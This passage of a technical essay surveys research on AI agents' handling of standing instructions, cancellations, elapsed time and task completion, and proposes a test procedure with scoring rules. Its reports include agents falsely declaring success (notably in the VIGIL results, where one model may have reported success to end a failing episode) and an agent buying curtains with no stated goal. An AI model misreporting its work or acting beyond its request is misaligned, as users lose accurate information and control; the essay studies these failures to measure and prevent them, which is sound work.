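| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37 | 26 | 46 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 30 | 19 | 5 |

Memory systems that only retrieve related information can make an agent act when it shouldn't. MemoryOS, one such system, cut Haiku's missed tasks from 37 to 27 but raised its wrong actions from 46 to 67. In another example, the user asked for a call to an insurance desk at a set time and later cancelled it. Two retrieval systems proposed the call too early because related events had caused them to retrieve the request, and one proposed it again after the cancellation. Pro-Memory waited, then dropped the call when the user cancelled.

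The comparison slightly overstates Pro-Memory's advantage. With the two Claude models, the system received feedback from the benchmark's scorer after each simulated day, and a household is unlikely to provide feedback so reliably. With GPT-4o on this test, it had no such feedback and beat the next-best memory system by only one point.

It is also unclear how much the stored list contributes. When Bei and colleagues discarded all pending goals at every new event, the score fell by only about two points. Replacing each goal's supporting messages with the most recent ones lowered Haiku's score by more than eight points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from checking the original request before acting.

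### Losing track of time

An agent that wakes up to carry out a standing instruction also has to judge whether its information is too old to rely on. If it read the bedroom thermometer three hours ago, it should read it again, but it doesn't need to look up the user's address every morning.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on whether an agent should use a tool again or answer from what it already had. The researchers wrote over 1,800 conversations in 76 settings, from stock markets to archives, and varied how much time passed before the user's last question. Annotators decided which of the two the agent should do. The researchers then tested 18 models on the cases where the annotators clearly agreed, using a measure on which guessing scores 50%.

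No model scored much above 55% without timestamps, or above 65% with a timestamp on every message. Timestamps made most models use tools more often overall, even when people thought it pointless. These models also used tools more as the number of turns grew, as if they were judging elapsed time by the number of messages. A general reminder to consider elapsed time made almost no difference, but training on examples of people's choices helped a great deal. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

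*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a user returns after an event's date has passed. In one case, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, and the agent stores notes about fasting beforehand. On 5 June, the user asks how to plan the evening. The stored notes haven't changed, and nobody has recorded whether the check-up took place. Su and colleagues collected 940 responses to situations like this from five models.

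Most of the models checked the date without being told to, but they still treated the event as upcoming in 42 of the 92 scored responses that followed such a check. In 116 of the 346 responses with visible reasoning, the model wrote in its reasoning that the date had passed, then told the user to prepare anyway. The models did no better with a gap of four months than with one of 30 days.

Putting the current date in the user's message reduced the error from 71 to 28 of 118 matched cases. Telling the model that the event's date had passed reduced it from 73 to 0 of 123. The harness can compare the two dates with one line of code. But over half of the responses then used words associated with completion, such as having finished the check-up, although some only raised the possibility. The harness should therefore also tell the model that the outcome is unknown.

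Error rates varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the error in 20 of 24 cases after checking the clock, while its successor, V4.1-Flash, made it in none of 21. The stored notes also included an old plan to rest "tonight" and carry on "tomorrow", which made the mistake easy to make.

Cheng and colleagues tried a similar shortcut, giving models the elapsed time directly, but it helped little. This is probably because knowing the elapsed time is enough to tell that a check-up 30 days ago is over, but not whether a thermometer reading from three hours ago is still accurate. The harness also needs a lifetime for each kind of information, perhaps ten minutes for a temperature and a year for an address.

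### Where the instruction is kept

A language model keeps nothing between calls, and some evidence suggests that it carries little forward even within a single reply. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (*Goal Encoding in LLMs*, 2026) examined Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it wrote multi-step programs. They found a set of attention heads, the parts of a model that fetch information from earlier text, whose output revealed the next step before the model began to write it.

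The model can't keep that goal just by passing it from token to token. It processes each token (a word or part of a word) through 64 layers, and passing a result to a later token uses up a layer. The goal becomes readable only after about layer 40, so the model could pass it along for about 24 tokens, yet it lasted well beyond 30. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the task description, compares it with the code so far, and works out the goal again. When they changed what the relevant attention heads read from the task description partway through, the model switched to the substituted step about 94% of the time.

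This account is incomplete and based on short coding tasks. If it holds more widely, an instruction lasts only as long as its text stays where the model can read it. A harness that dropped the sentence about the bedroom when shortening a long conversation would remove the instruction. But the model can still reread a cancelled instruction that remains in the conversation, which may help explain relapse.

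An agent's instruction can be in three places at once, and cancelling it means something different in each.

| Where it is kept | How long it lasts | What cancelling requires |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Until the session ends or the harness cuts the text | The model has to give the later message precedence over the earlier one |
| A stored record | Until somebody changes it, across sessions and restarts | Someone has to mark the record as revoked |
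| The scheduler | Until the job expires or somebody deletes it, whether or not the model runs | Someone has to delete the job |

Suppose the user says "stop heating the bedroom at night", and the model agrees and never mentions it again. A test that checks only the conversation would count this as a success, but the heating will still come on at ten if nobody deleted the scheduled job. If the agent deletes the job but keeps a note that the user likes the bedroom at 17 °C, it may create the job again next week.

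The scheduled job would be safer if it contained no temperature and instead looked up the instruction currently in force at ten each night and applied it. The exception on 5 February, the change on 20 February and the cancellation on 10 March would then each need an update in only one place. If the job found no active instruction, it would do nothing.

### Keeping a ledger outside the model

Such a job consults a ledger, a list of instructions and their states that ordinary software maintains outside the model. Relying on the conversation instead requires no extra software and works with any phrasing. It may be good enough for a strong model with a few instructions in one session. But it offers no protection if the text disappears, and nobody can inspect which instructions the model currently treats as in force.

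Zhu's ledger keeps revoked requests on file but gives the model a fresh specification containing only the requests still in force. With Qwen3-8B, this cut relapse by 19 percentage points compared with letting the model retry after failed checks on the same budget, but delivering a request cost 1.49 times as much. For an agent that runs for months, a ledger could be cheaper than sending the whole conversation, because the harness could send a short list instead.

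Varshney and Yadav also tried a ledger with their untrained Llama model. Listing the active rules raised the share of conversations with no error from 29% to 39%, but relapse hardly changed. When the ledger also listed the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading, relapse rose from 13% to 38%. In Zhu's study, by contrast, a one-sentence note about a revocation helped, giving about a third of the ledger's benefit. The studies used different models and tasks, and one note distracts less than a list repeated at every turn. Until someone tests this on stronger models, it seems prudent to keep withdrawn instructions in the ledger for the software but leave them out of the model's input.

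The ledger that Varshney and Yadav tested was always correct because a program generated it from the script. In a real conversation, a model or some other system has to recognise that "oh, don't bother with the bedroom any more" revokes an instruction from February. If a model does this, its mistakes stay in the ledger. On PM-Bench, where the models wrote their own to-do lists, keeping a list raised GPT-5.4's score by one point but lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's by four and Mistral Large's by nearly nine.

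Sato proposes having the user confirm the entries. The paper sets out four requirements for such a ledger and compares them with the documentation of twelve existing mechanisms, including the automatic memory features of several products. None of the documentation covered all four. Confirming takes some of the user's attention, but a reply from the agent that describes the change, such as "I'll stop heating the bedroom at night, starting tonight", may be enough.

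## Recognising that a task is finished

A one-off request needs no ledger, because the agent should carry it out and then stop. Such a request is usually an achievement goal, but in the basic loop only the model decides when the agent has reached that goal. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, treats the model's decision to stop as the normal, successful end of a run, even though nothing has checked the result.

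A run on "turn on Bluetooth" can end in four ways.

| Outcome | What the agent did | What the user finds |
|---|---|---|
| Done and stopped | Turned Bluetooth on and said so | Nothing to fix |
| Done and still acting | Turned Bluetooth on and kept tapping | Bluetooth may be off again |
| Not done but declared done | Missed the switch and said Bluetooth was on | The headphones won't connect, and the user looks for the fault in the headphones |
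| Not done, and stopped without a claim | Ran out of steps | No answer, so the user checks the phone |

Acting after the task is complete is called over-execution. Declaring success too soon is one form of premature stopping. An ordinary success rate counts the last two outcomes as the same failure, and often the second as well, although they need different remedies. (An agent can also admit that it failed, which at least leaves the user correctly informed.)

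### Scoring the world and the report separately

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents VIGIL, a test that separates these outcomes. It has 1,000 episodes in simulated houses, divided equally among eight kinds of task, from pointing at a visible object to moving an obstacle before opening something. At each step the agent sees one picture from its own viewpoint, but is not told whether an action worked. It can move, look up or down, act on an object, or report.

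Each episode has a limit of 5 to 40 steps, and the agent can end it only by reporting a status, such as "success", "fail" or "closed". Software compares the report with the hidden state of the house. One score counts the episodes in which the agent reached the goal, and a second counts those in which it also reported this correctly.

The table sorts all 1,000 episodes for four of the 20 models. The last two rows are derived from the published rates.

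| Outcome | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Doubao-Seed-1.8 | Claude Sonnet 4 | InternVL3.5-38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal and reported it correctly | 564 | 371 | 211 | 174 |
| Reached the goal and never reported | 4 | 17 | 15 | 201 |
| Reported success without reaching the goal | 225 | 353 | 650 | 49 |
| Neither reached the goal nor reported | 180 | 232 | 62 | 516 |
| Any other report | 27 | 27 | 62 | 60 |

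Doubao and InternVL reached the goal almost equally often, in 404 and 399 episodes. But InternVL never reported in half of its 399, and mostly kept moving around the house instead. Slow recognition doesn't seem to be the problem, because when the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined closely did report correctly, each took one or two steps on average after reaching the goal.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite problem. In 88% of its false reports of success, it had made no measurable progress, not even by moving closer to the object. It may have misjudged the scene, or it may have reported success to end an episode that was going badly. VIGIL can't distinguish the two. The gap between Claude's two scores is only 4.1 percentage points, but it rarely reached a goal, so it had few chances to fail to report one.

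Chen and colleagues then added one signal for when an object was out of reach and another for when something blocked the way. Neither indicated whether the task was complete. These are the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Reached the goal | Reached it and reported correctly | False reports | No report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 | +4.0 | −17.6 |
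| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

The signals most helped models that already tended to report what they had achieved. InternVL ran into about 7 obstacles per episode instead of 12, but it failed to report just as often as before. Claude made far fewer false reports but did not complete many more tasks. It may have admitted failure in some of those cases instead, which would be an improvement, but VIGIL's success score does not count such admissions.

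This evidence all comes from one simulator, and the models tested are no longer the newest. Recognising that a task is finished is also easier in one respect for a phone agent, because it can usually read a setting back rather than judge it from a picture.

### One tap too many, one click too few

Phone agents have failed at tasks as simple as changing a setting. *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System* (Guo, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called OS-Atlas that could turn Bluetooth on and then keep tapping the switch, turning it off and on again. The paper shows the same behaviour with Wi-Fi. The agent's taps were valid and hit the right control, but it didn't recognise that the first one had finished the task.

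Guo and colleagues don't report how often this happened. On 50 longer phone tasks, OS-Atlas ran out of steps in 72% of attempts, but that figure includes tasks it never completed, so it isn't a rate of over-execution. M3A, an agent built on GPT-4o, ran out of steps in only 16% of attempts but stopped too early in 34%. Comparing only how often the two agents ran out of steps could therefore make M3A look better at stopping than it was.

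Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, found both errors in everyday use. Eight blind people spent three weeks giving commands to a desktop agent that ran on GPT-5, and the researchers later ran the same 1,258 commands on four other models. In one Excel task, the agent added a new sheet but did not declare the task done, and it kept pressing the button, adding more sheets. Someone using a screen reader may not come across the extra sheets until later, though a sighted user might notice them at a glance.

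The agents could also stop one click early. One was asked to save a Word file as a PDF. It opened the export option and chose PDF but never pressed the final "Save" button, so the user would have no PDF even though almost every step was right.

Termination failures occurred in 410 of the 2,148 partly completed attempts (19.1%), and in 17.6% of GPT-5's. The category includes stopping too early, continuing without effect, and repeating an action, so over-execution accounts for only part of it. The 410 failures are about 6.5% of all 6,290 attempts by the five models. But Kodandaram and colleagues classed some repeated loops as complete failures rather than partial completions, so the count of 410 omits some cases.

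### Commands that are safe to repeat

The damage from an extra action depends on the command. Programmers call a command idempotent if running it twice leaves the same result as running it once. Suppose Bluetooth is off, the workbook has three sheets and the heating is at 19 °C.

| Command | After one run | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set Bluetooth to on | On | On | On |
| Toggle Bluetooth | On | Off | On |
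| Add a sheet | 4 sheets | 5 sheets | 6 sheets |
| Set the heating to 21 °C | 21 °C | 21 °C | 21 °C |
| Raise the heating by 2 °C | 21 °C | 23 °C | 25 °C |

"Set to on" specifies the final state, so running it a second time changes nothing. A toggle reverses the current state, so an even number of taps leaves the setting where it started. Repeating "Add a sheet" doesn't undo the task, but each repeat leaves an extra sheet to delete.

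A harness can often replace a command that is risky to repeat with a safer one. It can offer the model "set Bluetooth to on" instead of a switch to tap, or "make sure there is a sheet called March" instead of "add a sheet". If an app offers only a toggle, the harness can read the setting first and tap the toggle only if the setting is off. Repeating even a safer command can override a change somebody made in between.

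Request identifiers stop a payment service from charging twice for a retried order, but they don't stop an agent that keeps adding sheets. In the Python version of Strands Agents, a second request with the same identifier waits for the first and receives its result. The extra sheets come from new calls within one run, so the software doesn't treat them as duplicates.

### When the surroundings suggest the next action

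An agent may keep acting partly because it still sees something it could do. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how far an agent's surroundings can drive its actions without a task. They took 400 moments from the middle of runs in a text-based household, a simulated science lab and a simulated online shop, and replaced the task with "xxxx" but kept the history, the current observation and the available actions. The model could act or ask the user a question.

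GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 81.3% of its responses in the household, 36.7% in the lab and 94.6% in the shop. The other four models also acted often, in most cases more than half the time. In the household, how often an agent acted depended heavily on whether the surroundings pointed to a specific next step. For example, if the agent had just picked up a phone and arrived at a closed safe, the obvious next step was to open the safe. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when there was such a step, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

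Not all of these actions were mistakes, since looking around can be sensible when the task is unclear, but buying something is harder to defend. In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus was on a curtain page where the previous action had selected grey. It noted that nobody had stated the goal, inferred that grey must have been a requirement because it had been selected, and bought the curtains.

In the terms used for household rules, the observation had become the trigger. The task should have acted as a guard condition, so that an agent holding the phone, with the safe closed, would open the safe only if the user wanted the phone in it, but the agents often acted without that guard. Acting on observations in this way could also cause over-execution. If a user asks an agent only to find grey curtains, the task is finished once the page is open, but the "buy now" button is still there and the agent might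 click it. This link is an inference, because Liu and colleagues didn't test finished tasks.

The researchers also looked for a cause in training. As seven models learned from recorded runs, they attended less to the words of the task and more to the current observation. This makes sense if the observation is usually enough to predict the recorded action. The researchers then swapped in a different task that made the recorded action wrong. As training went on, the models generally became more likely to take that action anyway.

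Having the model restate the task didn't fix this. One model correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, as the original run had done. Liu and colleagues had more success with a training penalty that applies when changing the task affects the model's predictions less than it did at the start of training. This raised Qwen3-8B's average success rate on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6%. They don't fully explain why training has this effect, and most of their training experiments used small models.

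For a one-off request, the harness could make the agent less likely to keep acting by closing the page or withdrawing the "buy" tool once the task is complete. This works only if the system can detect completion.

### How often newer agents get the ending right

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on this in September 2026. Agents wrote programs to control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, such as stacking bowls or opening a microwave, with three attempts at each. Unlike in VIGIL, they received feedback on the robot's movements and contacts. An agent was supposed to end each attempt by declaring whether it had succeeded, and a hidden checker determined whether it actually had.

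| | GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's harness | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 55 of 75 | 37 of 75 | 34 of 75 |
| Ended with a correct claim | 68 of 75 (90.7%) | 50 of 75 (66.7%) | 42 of 75 (56.0%) |
| Claims of success that were true | 54 of 57 | 36 of 49 | 30 of 41 |
| Failures it admitted | 14 of 20 | 14 of 38 | 12 of 41 |
| Ended without a claim | 3 | 12 | 21 |

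When Astra said a task was done, it was right about 95% of the time, compared with about 73% for Opus. Part of Astra's lead comes from being better at the tasks. Claiming success every time would have been right in 55 of Astra's attempts and 37 of Opus's in the benchmark's harness. Each agent's actual reports were right in 13 more attempts than that.

The two Opus results differ mainly because of the limits on tool calls and robot time. When Opus made a claim, it was right 79% of the time in one harness and 78% in the other. But the limits cut off more attempts in Claude Code, including three in which the robot had already completed the task. The effect was stronger for Claude Sonnet 5, where 70 of 75 attempts ended without a claim, almost all at a limit. Lyu and colleagues count these separately from wrong claims, since nobody knows what the agent would have concluded.

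The benchmark also allows some kinds of over-execution. In the bell-ringing task, it checks only that the required contact happened at some point, so an agent that rang the bell ten times could still pass.

### Choosing a stopping rule

A harness can leave the decision to the model, check the result itself, or impose a limit. Each rule handles the Bluetooth and Excel tasks differently.

| Rule | "Turn on Bluetooth" | "Add a sheet" | When it stops too early |
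|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides | It may keep tapping | It may keep adding sheets | The model assumes that a failed action worked |
| Something outside the model checks | The run ends when the phone reports that Bluetooth is on | The run ends when there is one more sheet than before | The check covers only part of the request |
| The run has a limit | Bluetooth ends up on or off, depending on the number of taps | The limit caps the number of extra sheets | The task needs more steps than expected |

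Letting the model judge whether a task is finished is the most flexible stopping rule. It is often the only one available, because some criteria, such as whether an email is polite enough, can't be measured with a sensor. This rule also failed in most of the cases above, with agents stopping too early in some and too late in others.

An outside check is best when software can read the result directly, but it has to test the right thing. A check for a sheet called March would pass as soon as the agent created the sheet, even if the user also wanted the month's figures in it. If the task is to add a sheet, the harness has to count the sheets before the agent starts, because a workbook that already has several looks much like one in which the task is finished.

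Another language model can do the checking when software can't, but its verdict may be unreliable too. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to diagnose failed runs using a list that treats acting past completion, stopping early and repeating steps without reason as separate failures. GPT-5.1, the best model working without extra structure, was right only 18.15% of the time. Finding the cause of a failure is harder than judging whether Bluetooth is on, so a checker should do much better on simple tasks. The result is more relevant to long runs, where the checker has to follow dozens of steps.

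Step limits guarantee that a run ends, but not that it ends in a good state. Guo and colleagues allowed about twice as many steps as a person would need. Suppose an agent is told to turn Bluetooth on, and it keeps tapping the switch until it runs out of steps. If reaching and first tapping the switch takes three steps, the limit is six, and the agent taps four times, leaving Bluetooth off. If it takes four steps, the limit is eight, and the agent taps five times, leaving Bluetooth on. A test that checked only the final setting would fail the first run and pass the second, although the agent made the same mistake in both.

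Strands Agents can cap the number of turns or the amount of text a model processes, which roughly caps the cost. But it checks these limits only between turns, after any tools the model has requested have finished. If a model requests three new sheets in one turn, the agent creates all three, even with a limit of one turn. The count also restarts with each run, so an agent scheduled to run every hour can use its full limit each time.

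Some agents, such as the phone agent Mobile-Agent-E, which Guo and colleagues also tested, stop when they detect a repeated action. This check would eventually end the Bluetooth loop, though only after some unwanted taps, and it could wrongly interrupt an agent that has to press "volume up" five times.

The rules work better together. When the model declares the task finished, the harness can check the result and have the model continue if something is missing. If the robots' hidden checker had worked this way, it would have caught all 13 of Opus's false claims of success in the benchmark's harness, but not the 12 attempts that ended without a claim. The harness can also check after each action and end the run as soon as a fully specified goal is met, which would prevent the second tap on the Bluetooth switch.

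The limit can then be higher for commands that are safe to repeat and lower for the others. Repeating "set to on" does little harm, so the agent can try again when it is unsure. After "add a sheet" or "place the order", it should check the result before repeating the command, and ask the user if it still can't tell whether the command worked. If the run hits its limit, the harness should check the current state and report it, for example "Bluetooth is on, but I ran out of steps before your headphones connected."

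## Testing an agent

Suppose an agent should turn a fan off at 6:40 but doesn't, and somebody turns it off before bed. Checking the fan at 6:30 and again the next morning would miss the failure, so a test has to follow the fan all evening. It also has to compare requests that should end with similar ones that shouldn't. The procedure below is a proposal for doing both, combining methods that researchers have used separately. Anyone with a simulated home and an agent to test could run it.

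### Writing the pairs

Each pair puts two requests in the same home at the same moment, but the action should last for a different length of time.

| The change or rule should last | It should end | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| "Turn the fan on." | "Keep the fan on while I cook." | The wording |
| "Turn on captions. My son is deaf." | "Turn on captions for this film." | The wording |
| "Enable Reduce Motion", with an empty calendar | "Enable Reduce Motion", with an editing session in the calendar | The calendar |
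| "Text Maya whenever a parcel arrives." | "Text Maya when the parcel arrives." | The wording |

A contrast set is a group of test items that differ slightly but have different right answers. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposed them because models can do well on ordinary tests by relying on quirks of the data. For example, if every temporary request contained "while", an agent could pass by spotting that word. Some pairs should therefore differ only in the calendar or the state of the home.

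Software can check that two tests differ only in the instruction. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) does this for robots given different instructions in identical scenes. Of 158,628 candidate pairs, 157,668 passed the automatic check.

Several people who didn't write the requests should then label them. They will probably find it easier to answer a concrete question, such as "If the user stops cooking at 6:40, should the fan still be on at 7:00?", than to decide whether a request is "temporary". The possible answers are yes, no and "the agent should ask". If the fan is an extractor above the hob, many people will say no even for "turn the fan on", so requests about a ceiling fan on a hot evening make a better pair.

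Sirdeshmukh and Wetter required their reviewers to agree unanimously, but a few people can all agree by chance. If 60% of people read a request one way and 40% the other, three labellers will all agree 28% of the time, and five will all agree 9% of the time. With ten labellers, at least nine will agree only about 5% of the time, so nine out of ten is a reasonable threshold.

Requests on which too few labellers agree go into a separate set, which tests whether the agent asks for clarification. Before moving them, the tester should check that the labelling question was clear. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) separates disagreement caused by legitimate differences in interpretation from disagreement caused by vague instructions to the labellers, and better instructions can fix only the second kind.

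### Six runs for each request

The scene can vary in four ways: the hob may already be on when the user speaks, cooking may pause and resume, cooking may never end, and the user may cancel or the system may restart. That makes 24 combinations, or 1,920 runs for 40 pairs. Software testers often cut such numbers with pairwise testing, which chooses combinations so that every two settings occur together at least once, and six are enough here.

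| Run | Hob at the start | Cooking pauses and resumes | Cooking ends | Interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | No | Yes | None |
| 2 | On | Yes | No | None |
| 3 | Off | No | No | The user cancels |
| 4 | On | Yes | Yes | The user cancels |
| 5 | Off | Yes | Yes | The system restarts |
| 6 | On | No | No | The system restarts |

This reduces the total to 480 runs. The six runs include only some combinations of three settings, so they may miss a fault that needs a particular three at once. Most of the faults described so far need only one or two. Both requests in a pair get the same six scripts, and only the right response differs.

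The interruptions should come near a time limit, because timing mistakes tend to occur there. In run 5, for example, the system could go down at 6:38 and come back at 6:45, so that cooking ends at 6:40 while the harness isn't running. In run 4, the user could cancel one minute before the agent is due to act.

People have to label these situations too, since the right behaviour after a restart depends on the device. For *When Smart Devices Are Stupid*, He, Martinez and colleagues surveyed 72 owners of smart devices about their bad experiences, and 25 reported frustration after a power cut or network failure. The paper gives the example of a power cut from 7 p.m. to 1 a.m. A lamp that was on at 7 p.m. should probably stay off when the power returns, because people are asleep, but they may want the air conditioning to come back on.

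Tasks in which the awaited event never happens reveal whether an agent gives up or guesses. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that watch a website for an event, and in 20 of its 100 tasks the event never occurs. An agent could pass many of the other tasks by waiting until just before the time limit and reporting that the event had occurred, but it would fail these 20. GPT-5.4 with a simple sleep tool passed only 14 of them. It sometimes stopped early even though it recognised that the event had not happened yet.

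If the hob never reports that it is off, an agent might reasonably turn the fan off after three hours and tell the user. The tester should decide before the test whether that counts as a pass.

### A clock that skips the waiting

A simulated clock avoids a week's wait for each result. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated organisation, moves its clock straight to the next event. Each of the agent's turns takes 30 simulated seconds however long the model really needs, so a slow server can't make the agent late. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a test of phone agents, instead counts the model's thinking time, which is fairer if the user would notice the delay. A fixed time per turn is better for the test described here, because it is about what the agent plans rather than how fast it is.

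The restart runs also need a way to stop the agent and bring it back with its memory. *SCLATE* (2026) describes a scheduler that can do this. Its clock runs normally while the agent or a background job is busy and jumps ahead when nothing is happening.

The run should continue for eight days after cooking ends, whenever that is, with a meal every evening. An agent that took "while I cook" to mean every meal will turn the fan on again the next day. Eight days is also long enough to reveal a standing rule that lapses after a week, as recurring tasks in Claude Code do.

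### Scoring the whole record

For every change, the simulator should record the time, the old and new settings, and whether the agent, a stored rule, a person or the device made it. A program then compares this record with the expected one. Suppose the fan is on low, the user says "keep the fan on high while I cook", and cooking ends at 6:40. The program counts five kinds of error.

| Error | Example |
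|---|---|
| Missed firing | Cooking starts, and the fan stays on low |
| Extra firing | The fan goes to high the next evening |
| Late stop | The fan goes back to low at 7:10 |
| Missing restoration | The agent turns the fan off at 6:40, although it was on low before |
| Action after revocation | The user cancels at 6:20, and the agent sets the fan to high at 6:25 |

A request passes only if all five counts are zero. Each mistake should count once, so an action after a cancellation doesn't also count as an extra firing. Turning the fan off at 6:10 is an extra firing, since nobody asked for it then. If the fan is still on high when the run ends, that counts as a late stop lasting until the end of the run. The program should also record how late each stop was, because stopping two minutes late is a very different failure from stopping two days late.

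Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, likewise score different kinds of error separately, so that one early mistake doesn't hide what the agent did right. All seven models they tested were weakest at putting tool calls in the right overall order.

Froger and colleagues check every action that changes something against a reference list, and don't limit how often the agent looks things up. The number of actions must match the list, and they must follow any required order. An action with a set delay must come no more than 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late. A household test can allow a timing error of a minute or two. It should also ignore harmless repeats, such as setting a fan to high when it is already on high.

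The checking program needs testing too. In mutation testing, software engineers plant small faults in a program to see whether its tests detect them. Froger and colleagues did something similar with correct records, making some changes that should make a record fail the check and others that shouldn't. Here, the tester could delay the "off" command by 20 minutes, delete it or duplicate it, and check that the right count goes up each time.

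The paper's checker matched human labels on 98% of 450 real runs. A language model that judged the whole run by itself matched them on only 72%, and barely half of the runs it passed had actually succeeded.

### Two checks on ten steps

Temporal logic can express some of these rules exactly. In *AutoTap*, Zhang, He and colleagues asked 71 owners of smart devices what should always or never be true in their homes, and found that nearly all the answers fitted seven templates. Two of these are close to what a test of stopping and cancelling needs: "[event] should always happen within [time] after [event]" and "[event] should never happen when [state]".

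Suppose the user has said "keep the fan on whenever the hob is on". The first check is that when the hob goes off, the fan must be off by the next step:

□(hob_goes_off → (¬fan ∨ ○¬fan))

The second is that after a cancellation, the agent must not turn the fan on unless the user asks again:

□(cancel → (¬turn_on W new_request))

The weak "until" (W) is the right operator because the user may never ask again. The record below has one step every ten minutes.

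| Step | What happens | Hob | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hob goes on, and the agent turns the fan on | On | On |
| 2 | Nothing | On | On |
| 3 | The hob goes off | Off | On |
| 4 | Nothing | Off | On |
| 5 | The agent turns the fan off | Off | Off |
| 6 | The hob goes on, and the agent turns the fan on | On | On |
| 7 | The user cancels the instruction, and the agent turns the fan off | On | Off |
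| 8 | A job that the agent forgot to delete turns the fan on | On | On |
| 9 | The hob goes off, and the agent turns the fan off | Off | Off |
| 10 | Nothing | Off | Off |

The fan was off before the request and is off at step 10, so a check of the final state would pass this record. The first formula fails at step 3 because the fan is still on at steps 3 and 4. It holds at step 9, where the fan goes off at once. The second formula fails because of step 8, which comes after the cancellation at step 7 with no new request in between. A job that the agent set up counts as the agent's action. The score is one late stop (20 minutes) and one action after revocation.

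An agent that never touched the fan would satisfy both formulas, so the test must also count missed firings. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about the requirement that a window stay shut in the rain. Rules that never allowed it to open, even in sunshine, would meet that requirement but be useless.

A record can also end too soon for a formula to be checked. If the run had stopped at step 3, the first formula would refer to a fourth step that doesn't exist, and the checker would have to treat the formula as either a pass or a failure. Continuing the run well past its expected end usually avoids this. Steps in real records also aren't evenly spaced in time. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) explains that metric temporal logic adds time limits to the operators, so the first check can use "within ten minutes" instead of "by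 the next step".

### What 30 out of 40 means

A pair passes only if the agent handles both requests correctly. Run 1 has no interruption, and its results can serve as the main score. Here is how four simple agents would do in that run.

| Agent | Single requests passed | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Treats everything as permanent | 40 of 80 | 0 of 40 |
| Treats everything as temporary | 40 of 80 | 0 of 40 |
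| Tosses a coin for each request | About 40 of 80 | About 10 of 40 |
| Reads every request correctly | 80 of 80 | 40 of 40 |

The first agent leaves the fan on after both "turn the fan on" and "keep the fan on while I cook", which is right only for the first request. It does the same in every pair, so it scores 50% on single requests even though it never distinguishes the two requests in a pair.

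Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, work out general limits on the number of pairs passed. If an agent gets *a* of the 2*n* requests in *n* pairs right, it passes at most *a*/2 pairs and, when *a* is larger than *n*, at least *a* − *n*. An agent that gets 60 of 80 requests right (75%) has therefore passed between 20 and 30 of the 40 pairs, so it may be telling the requests apart in only half of them.

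Suppose an agent passes 30 of 40 pairs, or 75%. Another 40 pairs of the same kind would probably give a slightly different number. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range:

```
centre     = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)
```

Here p is 0.75, n is 40, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The centre is 0.728 and the half-width is 0.130, so the interval runs from about 60% to 86%. The Wilson interval also gives sensible results when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%. For 40 passes out of 40, the simplest textbook formula gives a range from 100% to 100%, while Wilson gives 91% to 100%.

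This range is too wide to rank similar agents, and narrowing it to about five percentage points either side would take nearly 300 pairs. If a second agent passes 34 of the same pairs, a better comparison uses only the pairs on which the two agents differ. For example, the second agent alone might have passed seven and the first alone three. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 34% of the time.

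A model can also behave differently on the same request. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and check what agents do, treats their safety as a matter of probability. The tester should therefore run each pair several times, but five runs of 40 pairs don't amount to 200 separate pairs. Counting them as 200 would shrink the interval to about 69% to 80%, which is too narrow if the agent keeps failing the same pairs. It is better to average the five runs for each pair, then calculate the uncertainty across the 40 averages. The tester can also report how many pairs the agent passed every time. An agent that passes a pair 90% of the time will pass all five runs only 59% of the time.

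### Finding the cause of a failure

Suppose the agent failed ten pairs. It may have misread the request, read it correctly but made no plan for the end, or made a plan that didn't work. The tester can rerun the failed pairs with one thing changed at a time, much as Seo et al. and Chen et al. changed the feedback their agents received. The tester should also rerun them unchanged, because some will pass by luck. If two of the ten pass unchanged and seven pass with a change, the change probably helped with about five.

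The first step is to ask the agent for its rule, meaning what will start the action, what will end it and what it will put back. If it replies to "keep the fan on while I cook" with "the fan will stay on until you turn it off", it has misread the request. If it states the right end but schedules nothing, the error came after it interpreted the request.

Stating the rule may change what the agent does next, so it is safer to ask in one copy of the conversation and let the agent act in another. An agent that answers correctly may still act wrongly. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can recognise that a question is ambiguous and still rarely ask what the user meant.

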